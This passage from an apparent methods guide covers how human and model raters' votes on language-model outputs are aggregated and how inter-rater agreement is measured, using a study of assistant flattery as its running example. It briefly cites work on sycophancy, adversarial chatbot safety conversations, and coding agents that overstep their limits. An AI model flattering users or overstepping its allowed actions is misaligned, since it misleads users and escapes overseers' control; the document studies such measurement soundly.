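| Accuracy | Empty | 30 items, 2 votes, 70% | 75 items, 3 votes, 92% | Empty |
| Courtesy | 60 items, 3 votes, 73% | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Harmful advice | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The team's 1,965 votes are spread unevenly across three axes, so the total alone, though accurate, would mislead readers. About three-quarters of the votes are about flattery. The accuracy result for business plans comes from only ten prompts, with two votes on each answer and the lowest agreement in the table, and raters judged courtesy only on poems.

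Collecting more votes on flattery would not fill the other rows. *AGORA* uses ratings on one axis to improve estimates on another, by estimating how strongly the two are related. This is a sensible use of limited data, but a remedy such as fine-tuning can change the relationship. For example, the unchanged assistant's plain answers might usually be accurate, but fine-tuning might teach it to sound plain whether or not it has checked the facts. Only accuracy ratings of the fine-tuned assistant's answers would show this.

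Columns have the same limitation. An assistant that has learned to hold back praise might be cold towards someone who has just lost their job, and 300 answers about poems, plans and code wouldn't show it. Some cells can be left empty without harm, such as factual accuracy for opinions about poems, which contain few facts to check. The team should give a reason for each empty cell so that readers can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

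Even a filled cell in the table can be uninformative, as HUMAINE's trust votes were, so in a pairwise study it helps to add the share of ties. The table also can't show qualities that nobody thought to include. For example, sycophancy wasn't among HELM's seven metrics.

### Datasheets and what papers leave out

A coverage table does not show who the raters were or what they read before voting. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the third version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for recording these details. The form's five parts cover the study's publications and resources, the systems under test, the outputs and raters, the qualities rated, and ethics. Its questions include whether the raters were experts, whether the researchers already knew them, and whether any of the researchers were also raters.

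Researchers fill in the form's section on qualities once for each quality rated. They give the name and definition that raters saw, and report how well raters agreed with one another and with their own earlier votes. The definition matters because studies can use the same name for different qualities. "Sycophancy" might mean excessive praise in one study and agreeing with a user's mistakes in another. For the same reason, researchers also record the closest match in a standard list of qualities.

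Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, as part of preregistration, and attaching it to the paper afterwards. The datasheet records the number of outputs per system only once for the whole experiment, with room to explain any variation, so a team that rates different items on different axes should also attach a coverage table.

Most papers report far less than this. Mei and colleagues checked for 20 details and expected about 15 or 16 of them to apply to a typical study. The median paper reported seven, and only five of the 284 reported more than 13. The checkers gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague, so these figures overstate how well papers report them. Mei and colleagues argue that one paragraph can hold most of what readers need, and offer a description of their own study as a template. That paragraph gives their agreement on yes-or-no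 questions as 73%, but their methods section gives it as 81%, so a short summary can also introduce errors.

Papers tend to report the easy details. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, papers gave the method of recruiting raters for 90.4% of tasks and the number of items for 86.0%, but mentioned raters' language proficiency for only 24.0%.

Checklists haven't clearly fixed this. In 2022, major conferences on language technology began asking authors to complete one that covers data, annotation and ethics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting had been improving since 2018, didn't jump substantially when the checklist was introduced, and improved more slowly afterwards. This doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect, because a similar one at another conference may have changed authors' habits a year earlier. A likely weakness is that authors fill in these checklists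 themselves and, as Mei and colleagues point out, peer reviewers rarely check the answers.

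## How are several raters' votes turned into one result?

The flattery team used majority vote to reduce 1,500 votes to three counts of 40, 28 and 22 flattering answers out of 100. This method is simple, but it discards how many raters agreed on each answer. If all five raters flag the same 22 answers in one arm, and only three raters flag each of 22 answers in another, both arms score 22, even though those answers received 110 flattery votes in the first arm and 66 in the second.

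### What a vote can show

A score or a yes-or-no vote describes a single answer, while a pairwise choice or a ranking only shows how answers compare. If both answers in a pair are terrible, neither a choice nor a tie records that. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives this as a reason to use scores. But scores stop being informative when every model is good, because most answers get a 4 or a 5. *From "Help" to Helpful* (2026), a study of models in online mental health services, deals with this ceiling effect by sorting answers into categories before ranking them. Averaging scores also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not use the scale that way.

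Ranking many answers at once is tiring, so in some studies raters pick only the best and worst of four. If a rater picks A as best and D as worst from answers A to D, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. One judgment gives the order of five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C unknown. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) scores each text by subtracting its "worst" votes from its "best" votes and dividing by the number of times it appeared.

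Popp, Keck and colleagues (2025), at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, compared four voting formats in *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*. Twenty people, five per format, judged the same eight texts from four models on qualities such as correctness and readability. They also gave written comments and interviews, which the paper counts as two further methods. From the results, Popp and colleagues estimated how many people a full study of the eight texts would need:

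| Format | Average time per person | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from 1 to 5 | 26 minutes | 13 | €69 |
| Yes or no | 33 minutes | 160 | €1,044 |
| Best and worst of four | 38 minutes | 153 | €1,170 |
| Pairwise choice | 61 minutes | 187 | €2,297 |

The number of people needed could be far off because it depends on effect sizes that Popp and colleagues estimated from only five people per format. The times are better evidence, although pairwise choice was slow partly because everyone saw all 28 possible pairs. GPT-4 came first overall and Mistral last in every format, but the order of Llama 2 and Luminous, which came between them, varied.

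Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that raters agreed about equally whether they scored model answers or chose between them. They gave 33 graduate students 720 pairs of answers, with two students per pair. Each student scored the answers one at a time and, in a separate session, chose between them. Chance-corrected agreement about which answer was better was 0.38 when Dsouza and Kovatchev worked it out from the scores and 0.40 for direct choices. Many researchers, however, favour pairwise choices because they expect raters to agree more. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives the usual reason, that choosing a winner is easier than assigning a score.

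The formats were not interchangeable, though, because a student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores only 60% of the time. Song and colleagues' translators did agree more when they saw two translations together, so the benefit may depend on the task. The translators marked specific errors, whereas the students judged "quality", which Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left undefined.

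### When a majority is better than one rater

Suppose each rater correctly identifies flattery 80% of the time. If three raters make independent mistakes, all three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. With five raters, it is right 94.2% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

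However, raters often make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of the answers mislead every rater, perhaps because the flattery sounds like technical feedback. If each rater is still right on 80% of all answers, they must be right on 0.8 / 0.9 = 88.9% of the other answers. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those, which is 86.9% of all answers. Adding raters doesn't correct the errors on the misleading answers, so no panel gets above 90%.

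| Raters | Independent mistakes | 10% of answers mislead everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Shared mistakes also make unanimous votes less reliable. When three raters make independent mistakes, 1.5% of their unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 13.8% for the misleading answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a severe case of this in a panel of nine language models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

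$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

Here *k* is the number of raters and φ̄ is the average correlation between their mistakes. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. A majority of independent raters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing models from different developers helped little, because their mistakes were almost as correlated as those of models from the same developer.

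Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, and a model that disagreed with most people may have had a defensible reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models' votes were worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimated that ten human votes were worth between four and six independent ones. The comparison favours people, because their majority defined the correct answers. Kohli also simulated the human votes by drawing from the pooled responses to each item, which hides any habits that particular people share.

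### Sending split votes to an adjudicator

An adjudicator is an extra rater, usually a more experienced one, who decides disputed cases. If the flattery study's five raters were independent and each right 80% of the time, they would split three to two on about 77 of the 300 answers. The majority would be wrong on about 17 answers, including 15 of those 77. An adjudicator who reviewed only the three-to-two splits, about a quarter of the answers, could therefore correct nearly all the mistakes.

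But an adjudicator helps only if they are more accurate than the majority vote, which is already right on 80% of the split answers. An adjudicator with 95% accuracy would cut the total number of mistakes from about 17 to 6. Few would do that well, since the split answers are probably harder than average. An adjudicator would also never see an answer that had misled all five raters.

Some teams have experts check a proposed label instead of voting. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this in *DICES Dataset* for safety ratings of chatbot conversations. One expert labelled each conversation and gave a reason, and a pool of five experts then verified the label. This takes less work than collecting several blind votes, but seeing the proposed label can anchor the people checking it. An adjudicator in the flattery study should therefore judge the answer before seeing how the votes split, and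 without knowing which arm produced it.

### Giving better raters more weight

Majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. Suppose that one rater is right 90% of the time, the other four are right 60% of the time, and half the answers are flattering. The majority is right on only 78.6% of answers, so the team would do better to follow the best rater alone. If that rater votes "flattering" and the other four vote "not flattering", the odds that the answer is flattering are

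$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^4 = 1.78$$

or a probability of 64%, despite the four-to-one vote against.

Teams rarely know how accurate their raters are. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate this without an answer key. Their method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label for each true answer. It can distinguish a rater who misses flattery from one who sees it everywhere. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the repeated estimation, which in the flattery study would go like this:

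1. Take the majority votes as provisional answers.
2. Compare each rater's votes with those answers to estimate the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate the probability that each answer is flattering.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities stop changing.

Weighting raters' votes with learned weights works when the raters differ in quality and make independent mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six such raters and found that learned weights beat a plain majority vote.

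The method estimates each rater's accuracy only from how the raters agree with one another. If three of the five raters misunderstand the rubric in the same way, they will look accurate because they agree, and the votes of the two who understand it will get less weight. When Kohli tried the method on the nine-model panel, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. On another set of sentences, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, still below the best single model's 91.2%. A team can guard against shared mistakes by including some items with known answers and checking the estimated accuracies against them.

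Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that each item belongs to a definite class. *AGORA* shows that this assumption reduces accuracy when the underlying quality is continuous. Flattery could be continuous, with many answers that are slightly too kind and no natural point at which kindness becomes flattery.

### Correcting for severity

Two equally careful raters may draw the line in different places. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, estimate where each rater draws it. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used one to study ratings of hate speech. It gives the odds that a rater chooses one response over the response just below it, such as "strongly agree" over "agree":

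$$\ln \frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = h - d - s - t_k$$

Here *P*(*k*) is the probability that the rater chooses response *k*, *h* is how hateful the comment is, *d* is how hard it is to get a high rating on the question, *s* is the rater's severity, and *t* is the extra difficulty of reaching response *k*. A severe rater gives lower ratings, as a severe examiner gives lower marks, and so flags fewer comments as hateful.

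For example, if a single yes-or-no question has *d* and *t* set to zero and a comment has *h* = 1, a rater with severity 0 will flag the comment 73% of the time, and a rater with severity 2 will flag it 27% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method could treat one of these raters as less accurate, whereas a Rasch model treats both as usable after adjusting for severity.

Sachdeva and Boudol asked nine language models to answer ten questions about each of 70 social media comments. More than 200 people had already rated each comment. All nine models were less severe than the median person, meaning they flagged comments more readily. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less. People wrote the comments, so these results may not apply to judging model outputs.

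The analysis also found a problem that the agreement figures didn't show. On a larger set of comments, the models' ratings of whether a comment called for violence agreed well (0.758 after correcting for chance). But the thresholds between the five responses were out of order, so a higher response didn't consistently require a more violent comment. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest merging neighbouring responses when this happens.

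A rater's severity can vary. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by almost half. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns that human severity can also drift over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a rater is equally severe towards everyone.

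The flattery study needs little correction of this kind, because every rater judges every arm. The correction is most useful in a split design, but it still requires raters to judge some of the same answers. If one rater sees only the unchanged assistant and another sees only the fine-tuned one, no formula can separate a severe rater from an assistant that flatters less.

### Turning pairwise votes into ratings

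The Bradley–Terry model turns pairwise votes into a rating for each competitor. On the scale familiar from chess, the probability that model *i* beats model *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

where *R* is a model's rating. Equal ratings predict an even split, and a lead of 120 points predicts two wins out of three.

Suppose the flattery team shows raters pairs of unlabelled answers and asks which is less flattering, collecting 60 votes for each pair of arms. The new prompt beats the unchanged assistant 40 to 20, fine-tuning beats the new prompt 36 to 24, and fine-tuning beats the unchanged assistant 45 to 15. A computer adjusts the ratings until each arm's predicted number of wins matches its actual number:

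| Arm | Wins out of 120 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81 | 1191 |
| New prompt | 64 | 1120 |
| Unchanged | 35 | 1000 |

Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the choice of 1000 for the unchanged assistant is arbitrary. The rating model could have predicted the result of the 60 votes between fine-tuning and the unchanged assistant from the other votes alone. Fine-tuning is favoured 3 to 2 over the new prompt, and the new prompt is favoured 2 to 1 over the unchanged assistant. Multiplying these odds gives 3 to 1 for fine-tuning over the unchanged assistant, which matches the actual vote of 45 to 15. A leaderboard can therefore rate hundreds of language models without comparing every pair.

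Arena's public leaderboard uses the same statistical model. Visitors see the two models' names only after voting, and Arena excludes votes they cast after that, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of technology companies. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard. Arena may show new or leading models more often than others, and it reweights the votes so that this doesn't bias the scores. It also publishes a version of the leaderboard that adjusts for style.

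The University of Michigan article *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings can be misleading when some models have far fewer comparisons than others. Reweighting may correct a bias towards certain match-ups, but a model with few votes will still have an uncertain score.

Arena reports a range of possible ranks for each model. The best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above the model's own. The worst is the number of models, including the model itself, whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In a 2025 example from *Arena-Rank*, by LMArena (Arena's name at the time), OpenAI's o3 scored 1079 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1061. That 18-point gap means that o3 would beat Gemini 2.5 Flash about 52.6% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score of seven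 neighbouring models in the example, but its interval allowed any rank from third to seventh.

### Is disagreement error or a difference of view?

All these methods produce a single label or rating, which makes sense if there is a right answer and raters sometimes miss it. If a rater approves a dangerous drug dose, reporting that "20% of raters considered it safe" presents a mistake as an opinion. Raters also get bored and click carelessly. Even Aroyo and colleagues, who created DICES to preserve disagreement, removed 19 of their 123 raters for reasons like working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

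Dsouza and Kovatchev's study also suggests that much disagreement doesn't come from stable differences of opinion. If two students disagreed because of their values, they would probably disagree about the same answers whether they scored them or chose between them directly. But the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, but careless or uncertain votes would produce a similar pattern.

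Dsouza and Kovatchev also tried to settle the most disputed pairs by combining the votes from both formats. Agreement on those pairs rose from −0.69, far worse than chance, to −0.11, slightly worse than chance. The pairs still had no clear label, so they argue that combining the votes has much the same effect as discarding the pairs. But the additional votes came from the same two students. New raters, or a clear definition of quality, might have settled many of those disputes.

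DICES provides the best evidence for keeping disagreement. After the removals, 104 people in the United States had each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. With so many votes, independent mistakes should largely cancel out. Yet the crowd's majority differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The experts Labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe when the crowd labelled them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%.

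This happened even though the crowd's threshold was low. Aroyo and colleagues counted a rater as calling a conversation unsafe if that person answered "yes" to any one of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems. The experts, who write safety guidelines for raters, may have spotted violations that the crowd missed, or they may have had a stricter idea of safety than the public, and we can't tell which from the votes. The 34% also doesn't apply to ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose a sample with many unsafe ones.

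Keeping the individual votes lets a team look for patterns that a majority label would hide. Suppose 40 of the 104 raters call a conversation unsafe, including 20 of the 22 Latine raters but only 20 of the other 82. The majority label is "safe", and anyone who receives only that label can't tell that nearly all the Latine raters disagreed. The team can still calculate a majority from the saved votes whenever it needs one.

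### Ranking models when groups disagree

Pairwise votes can hide disagreement too. Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three assistants A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Bradley–Terry can't represent this cycle, so it gives all three the same rating and predicts an even split in every pair.

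*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses an alternative from voting theory called a maximal lottery, which assigns each model a probability instead of a rating. A model drawn at random using those probabilities will win at least half the time on average against any opponent. In the cycle above, each assistant gets a probability of one-third. If one model beats every other, it gets a probability of 1, whereas Bradley–Terry may fail to rank it first. Adding an identical copy of a model splits that model's probability between the two copies and leaves the other models' probabilities unchanged, which is useful on a leaderboard where companies enter many variants.

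An ordinary maximal lottery pools everyone's votes. On Arena data, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the favourite on average but did much worse with users writing in some languages. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose *robust* lotteries, which protect the group that would fare worst. Their robust lottery for Arena spread the probability over four models. On held-out votes, it raised the win rate for the worst-served language groups and slightly lowered it for the best-served ones. Grouping HUMAINE's participants by ethnicity produced a similar trade-off.

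Protecting the worst-off group can give a small minority a lot of influence. Suppose 80% of users belong to a group that prefers assistant A to B by 60 to 40, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers B by 80 to 20. A wins 52% of all votes, so the ordinary lottery always chooses A, which wins only 20% of the time in the smaller group. The fully robust lottery chooses B 75% of the time and guarantees a win rate of at least 42.5% in either group. People who think each user should count equally will object that this lottery usually chooses the assistant the larger group likes less, but those who think a product should be acceptable to every group may consider that a fair trade-off.

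The result also depends on how the researchers group the voters. The public Arena data identified voters only by the language of their prompts, so the lottery couldn't protect groups defined by age or religion. A company that can release only one assistant still has to choose one, though it could use the lottery to decide which assistants to examine further.

### Matching the method to the question

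For questions with checkable answers, such as whether a quotation is genuine, the aim should be to find the correct answer, either by adjudicating or by giving accurate raters more weight. One specialist who can check the source may be more useful than five raters who have to guess.

With flattery, it is harder to tell whether a split vote reflects rater error, because people can honestly disagree about how much praise a poem deserves. The team could ask raters to explain their votes on a sample of the three-to-two splits. Majority vote is a sensible remedy if some raters overlooked a sentence, but if they applied the rubric carefully and still disagreed, the team should publish how the votes split alongside the majority result.

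For tone, humour or political balance, an adjudicator has no special authority, so reporting the spread of votes is more honest than reporting the adjudicator's decision. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) summarises the spread with vote entropy. For yes-or-no votes, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. With five raters, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. Entropy doesn't show who voted which way, so a team that expects groups of raters to differ should choose the groups before seeing the results and also report each group's votes separately.

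In safety ratings, missing a harmful answer may be worse than a false alarm, so a team can require fewer votes to flag an answer. With five independent raters who are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote catches 94.2% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5.8% of harmless ones. Requiring only two votes catches 99.3% but wrongly flags 26.3%. The extra false alarms are probably acceptable if a flag only prompts a second look, but they would badly inflate a published estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers.

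## How is agreement between raters calculated?

Many studies report both the combined result and a measure of how well the raters agreed. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters cast the same vote. This includes agreement by chance, since two people who voted without reading the answers would still agree on some items. Most other measures are meant to subtract chance agreement, and they differ mainly in how they estimate it.

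### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 answers is harmful:

| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 46 | 4 |
| Rater A: harmless | 4 | 46 |

They cast the same vote on 92 answers, so raw agreement is 0.92. Each rater calls half the answers harmful. If both had handed out those votes at random, they would have agreed on "harmful" for 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers and on "harmless" for another 25%, or half of the answers in all. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed measuring how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters had filled:

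$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.84$$

Here $p_o$ is observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. For yes-or-no votes, $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$, where *a* and *b* are the shares of answers each rater calls harmful. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below it.

The word "chance" is slightly misleading, because nobody observes the raters guessing. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that expected agreement comes from a model of how votes would fall without any real agreement, and that other models give other coefficients. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own voting rates, so it can rise when one rater becomes stricter than the other, even if they agree equally often. Suppose two raters agree on 80 of 100 answers and each flags 30 as harmful. Kappa is 0.52. If one flags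 20 and the other 40, and they still agree on 80, kappa rises to 0.55. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, pools both raters' votes before calculating expected agreement and gives 0.52 in both cases.

### Several raters

Fleiss' kappa extends the calculation to any fixed number of votes per item. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)}{K(K - 1)}$$

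where *K* is the number of votes on the item and $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes that item *i* received for category *j*. A four-to-one split gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0) / (5 × 4) = 0.6, because 6 of the 10 possible pairs agree. Suppose the votes in the flattery study fell like this:

| Raters who voted "flattering" | Answers | Share of pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.6 |
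| 3 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 140 | 1.0 |

Average agreement is 0.807. Of the 1,500 votes, 470 (31.3%) are "flattering", so expected agreement is 0.313² + 0.687² = 0.570, and Fleiss' kappa is (0.807 − 0.570) / (1 − 0.570) = 0.55. Fleiss' kappa is an extension of Scott's pi because it pools everyone's votes. Different people can rate different items, as long as every item has the same number of votes.

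In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three model raters judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The three pairs of raters agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of responses, an average of 72.2%. On average, each rater flagged 40% of responses as problematic. These figures give an expected agreement of 0.52 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42. Kappa alone doesn't show that part of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of responses, while the other two raters flagged about 36%.

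### Missing votes and ordered scales

Krippendorff's alpha, which comes from content analysis, starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between votes on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two votes in the study. Each item contributes whatever votes it has, so a few gaps don't matter, but an item with only one vote drops out. Researchers also choose how to measure the distance between two votes, which lets alpha handle scores as well as categories. Here is a tiny example with scores from 1 to 5:

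| Answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 2 | – |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| D | – | 3 | – |

Answer D drops out, leaving eight votes. If any two different scores count as a full disagreement, $D_o$ is 0.75 and $D_e$ is 0.82, so alpha is only 0.09. If disagreement is the squared difference between scores, $D_o$ is still 0.75, because votes on the same answer never differ by more than one point. But $D_e$ rises to 5.57, because votes on different answers are often three or four points apart, and alpha becomes 0.87. The 0.87 is fairer if the team cares about the general level of each answer. If the team will treat a 1 and a 2 differently, for instance by blocking one and releasing the other, the 0.09 may suit it better.

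Weighted kappa measures agreement between two raters and gives partial credit for near misses. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters graded models for analysing satellite and map data. On one dimension, their grades never differed by more than one level, and weighted kappa was 0.912, higher than the ordinary kappa.

When two raters label everything, alpha is only approximately equivalent to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes them as equivalent. Alpha pools the votes, so it is closer to Scott's pi. For the pair who flagged 20 and 40 answers, alpha is 0.53 and Cohen's kappa is 0.55.

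### When one label is rare

Now suppose the two raters judge 100 answers from a model that rarely gives harmful answers. Both label 2 answers harmful and 90 harmless. They disagree on the other 8, with each rater labelling 4 of them harmful. Raw agreement is 0.92, as before, but kappa falls from 0.84 to 0.29.

Each rater called 94 of the 100 answers harmless, so random votes in those proportions would agree 0.06² + 0.94² = 88.7% of the time. Agreement could exceed chance by at most 11.3 percentage points, and the raters exceeded it by 3.3, which gives a kappa of 3.3 / 11.3 = 0.29. A few answers can change kappa a lot. If the raters still flagged six answers each but had three in common instead of two, kappa would be 0.47, and with only one in common it would be 0.11. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.29 runs from about −0.07 to 0.65.

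Kappa is uninformative when a rater gives every item the same label. *ragR* (2026), which describes a software package for testing question-answering systems, explains that kappa is 0 if one rater uses a single label and the other uses both, and undefined if both give every item the same label. In the geospatial study, raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and kappa was 0. The study also reports a kappa of 0 for an attribute on which they agreed on all 14, which must be a mistake, because with perfect agreement kappa is either 1 or undefined. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) handles the same situation better by giving the raw count, 11 out of 11, and marking kappa as undefined.

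*TenetBench* (Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models help professionals breach their codes of ethics. Specialists rated how plausible the test requests were for each profession, and 98.2% of their ratings used the same label. Kappa was 0.000, although even the two raters who agreed least had 94.9% raw agreement. The low kappa isn't worrying, because the specialists didn't need to sort good requests from bad ones. Their ratings were a check on whether the requests were plausible, and they thought nearly all of them were.

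The low kappas in SpecEval, a study of whether models follow their developers' written rules, are harder to excuse. Three people judged whether 60 responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, and the kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.226, 0.014 and −0.023. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the large majority of compliant responses, but readers can't check that explanation because the paper doesn't report raw agreement or how often each person voted "compliant". A kappa of 0 would mean about 90% agreement if the raters called 95% of responses compliant. If they called 76% compliant, close to the rate when OpenAI's own model was the judge, agreement would be only about 64%, which is poor.

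Ahmed and colleagues therefore emphasize that each person agreed with the model raters at least as well as with the other people. But the third person's average kappa was 0.001 with the model raters and −0.004 with the other people, a difference too small to be meaningful with 60 responses.

A low kappa on a rare label sometimes reflects a real problem. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model raters with people at spotting coding agents that overstep their limits. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 for two rare kinds, which the paper attributes to their rarity. But when a label is so rare that chance would produce less than one shared flag, kappa can be negative only if the raters never flagged the same case. If that happened here, the high raw agreement came entirely from cases that neither rater flagged, and it doesn't show that the model can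 catch these violations.

### Should another coefficient replace kappa?

The main rival is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed to avoid this problem. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{1}{q - 1}\sum_{j=1}^{q} \pi_j(1 - \pi_j)$$

where *q* is the number of categories and $\pi_j$ is the share of all votes that went to category *j*. With two categories this is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, the probability that two votes drawn at random will differ. As one label becomes rare, this baseline shrinks, whereas kappa's grows. For the well-behaved model it is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) = 0.91.

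Supporters of AC1 argue that a coefficient should not fall sharply when raters agree on nearly everything. In simulations of yes-or-no votes by several raters, Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022, cited in *Multi-Label Agreement*) found that AC1 also often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They recommend AC1 when samples are small and labels are unbalanced.

The objection is that AC1 can remain high when the raters share no ability to recognise the rare label:

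| Votes on 100 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmful, raters split on 8 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Few harmful, raters split on 8 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.91 |
| Rater A flags 6, rater B always votes "harmless" | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Both raters flag 6% at random | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.87 |

AC1 is higher in the third row than in the second, even though rater B may not have read any answers in the third row, while the raters in the second row agreed on two harmful answers. The fourth row shows the average result of pure guessing. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's expected agreement can never exceed 0.5, even if some raters vote at random. Vach and Gerke (2023) conclude that replacing kappa with AC1 changes what researchers are estimating rather than fixing kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* also reports their argument.

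That objection seems right, so AC1 is a poor choice as the only figure for a study of rare harms. Kappa alone isn't much better, because many different patterns of votes could produce 0.29. Calculating agreement separately for each label helps more. For the well-behaved model, the raters cast 12 "harmful" votes, and the other rater agreed with 4 of them (33%). Of the 188 "harmless" votes, the other rater agreed with 180 (96%). These raters could give a fair idea of how many answers are harmful, but a single rater's votes are not a reliable way to identify which answers those are.

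Researchers can also choose whichever coefficient makes agreement look higher. Anichkov and colleagues chose AC1 before any annotations existed and reported kappa alongside it. When they compared their model rater with the final human labels on whether an answer broke the code, AC1 was 0.915 and kappa was 0.839. The gap was much larger on a question where nearly every answer had the same label, with an AC1 of 0.980 and a kappa of 0.545.

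A team can also reduce the problem by adding more harmful answers to the sample it uses to measure agreement. Kappa will then be more stable, but it will apply only to that enriched sample, not to the model's ordinary output.

### Scores and panels

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items:

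$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

Suppose both variances are 1, so the ICC for one rater is 0.5. If three raters score every item and make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the noise variance to a third and leaves the differences between items unchanged. The ICC of the average is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75. For *K* raters and a single-rater ICC of *r*, this is the Spearman–Brown formula:

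$$r_K = \frac{Kr}{1 + (K - 1)r}$$

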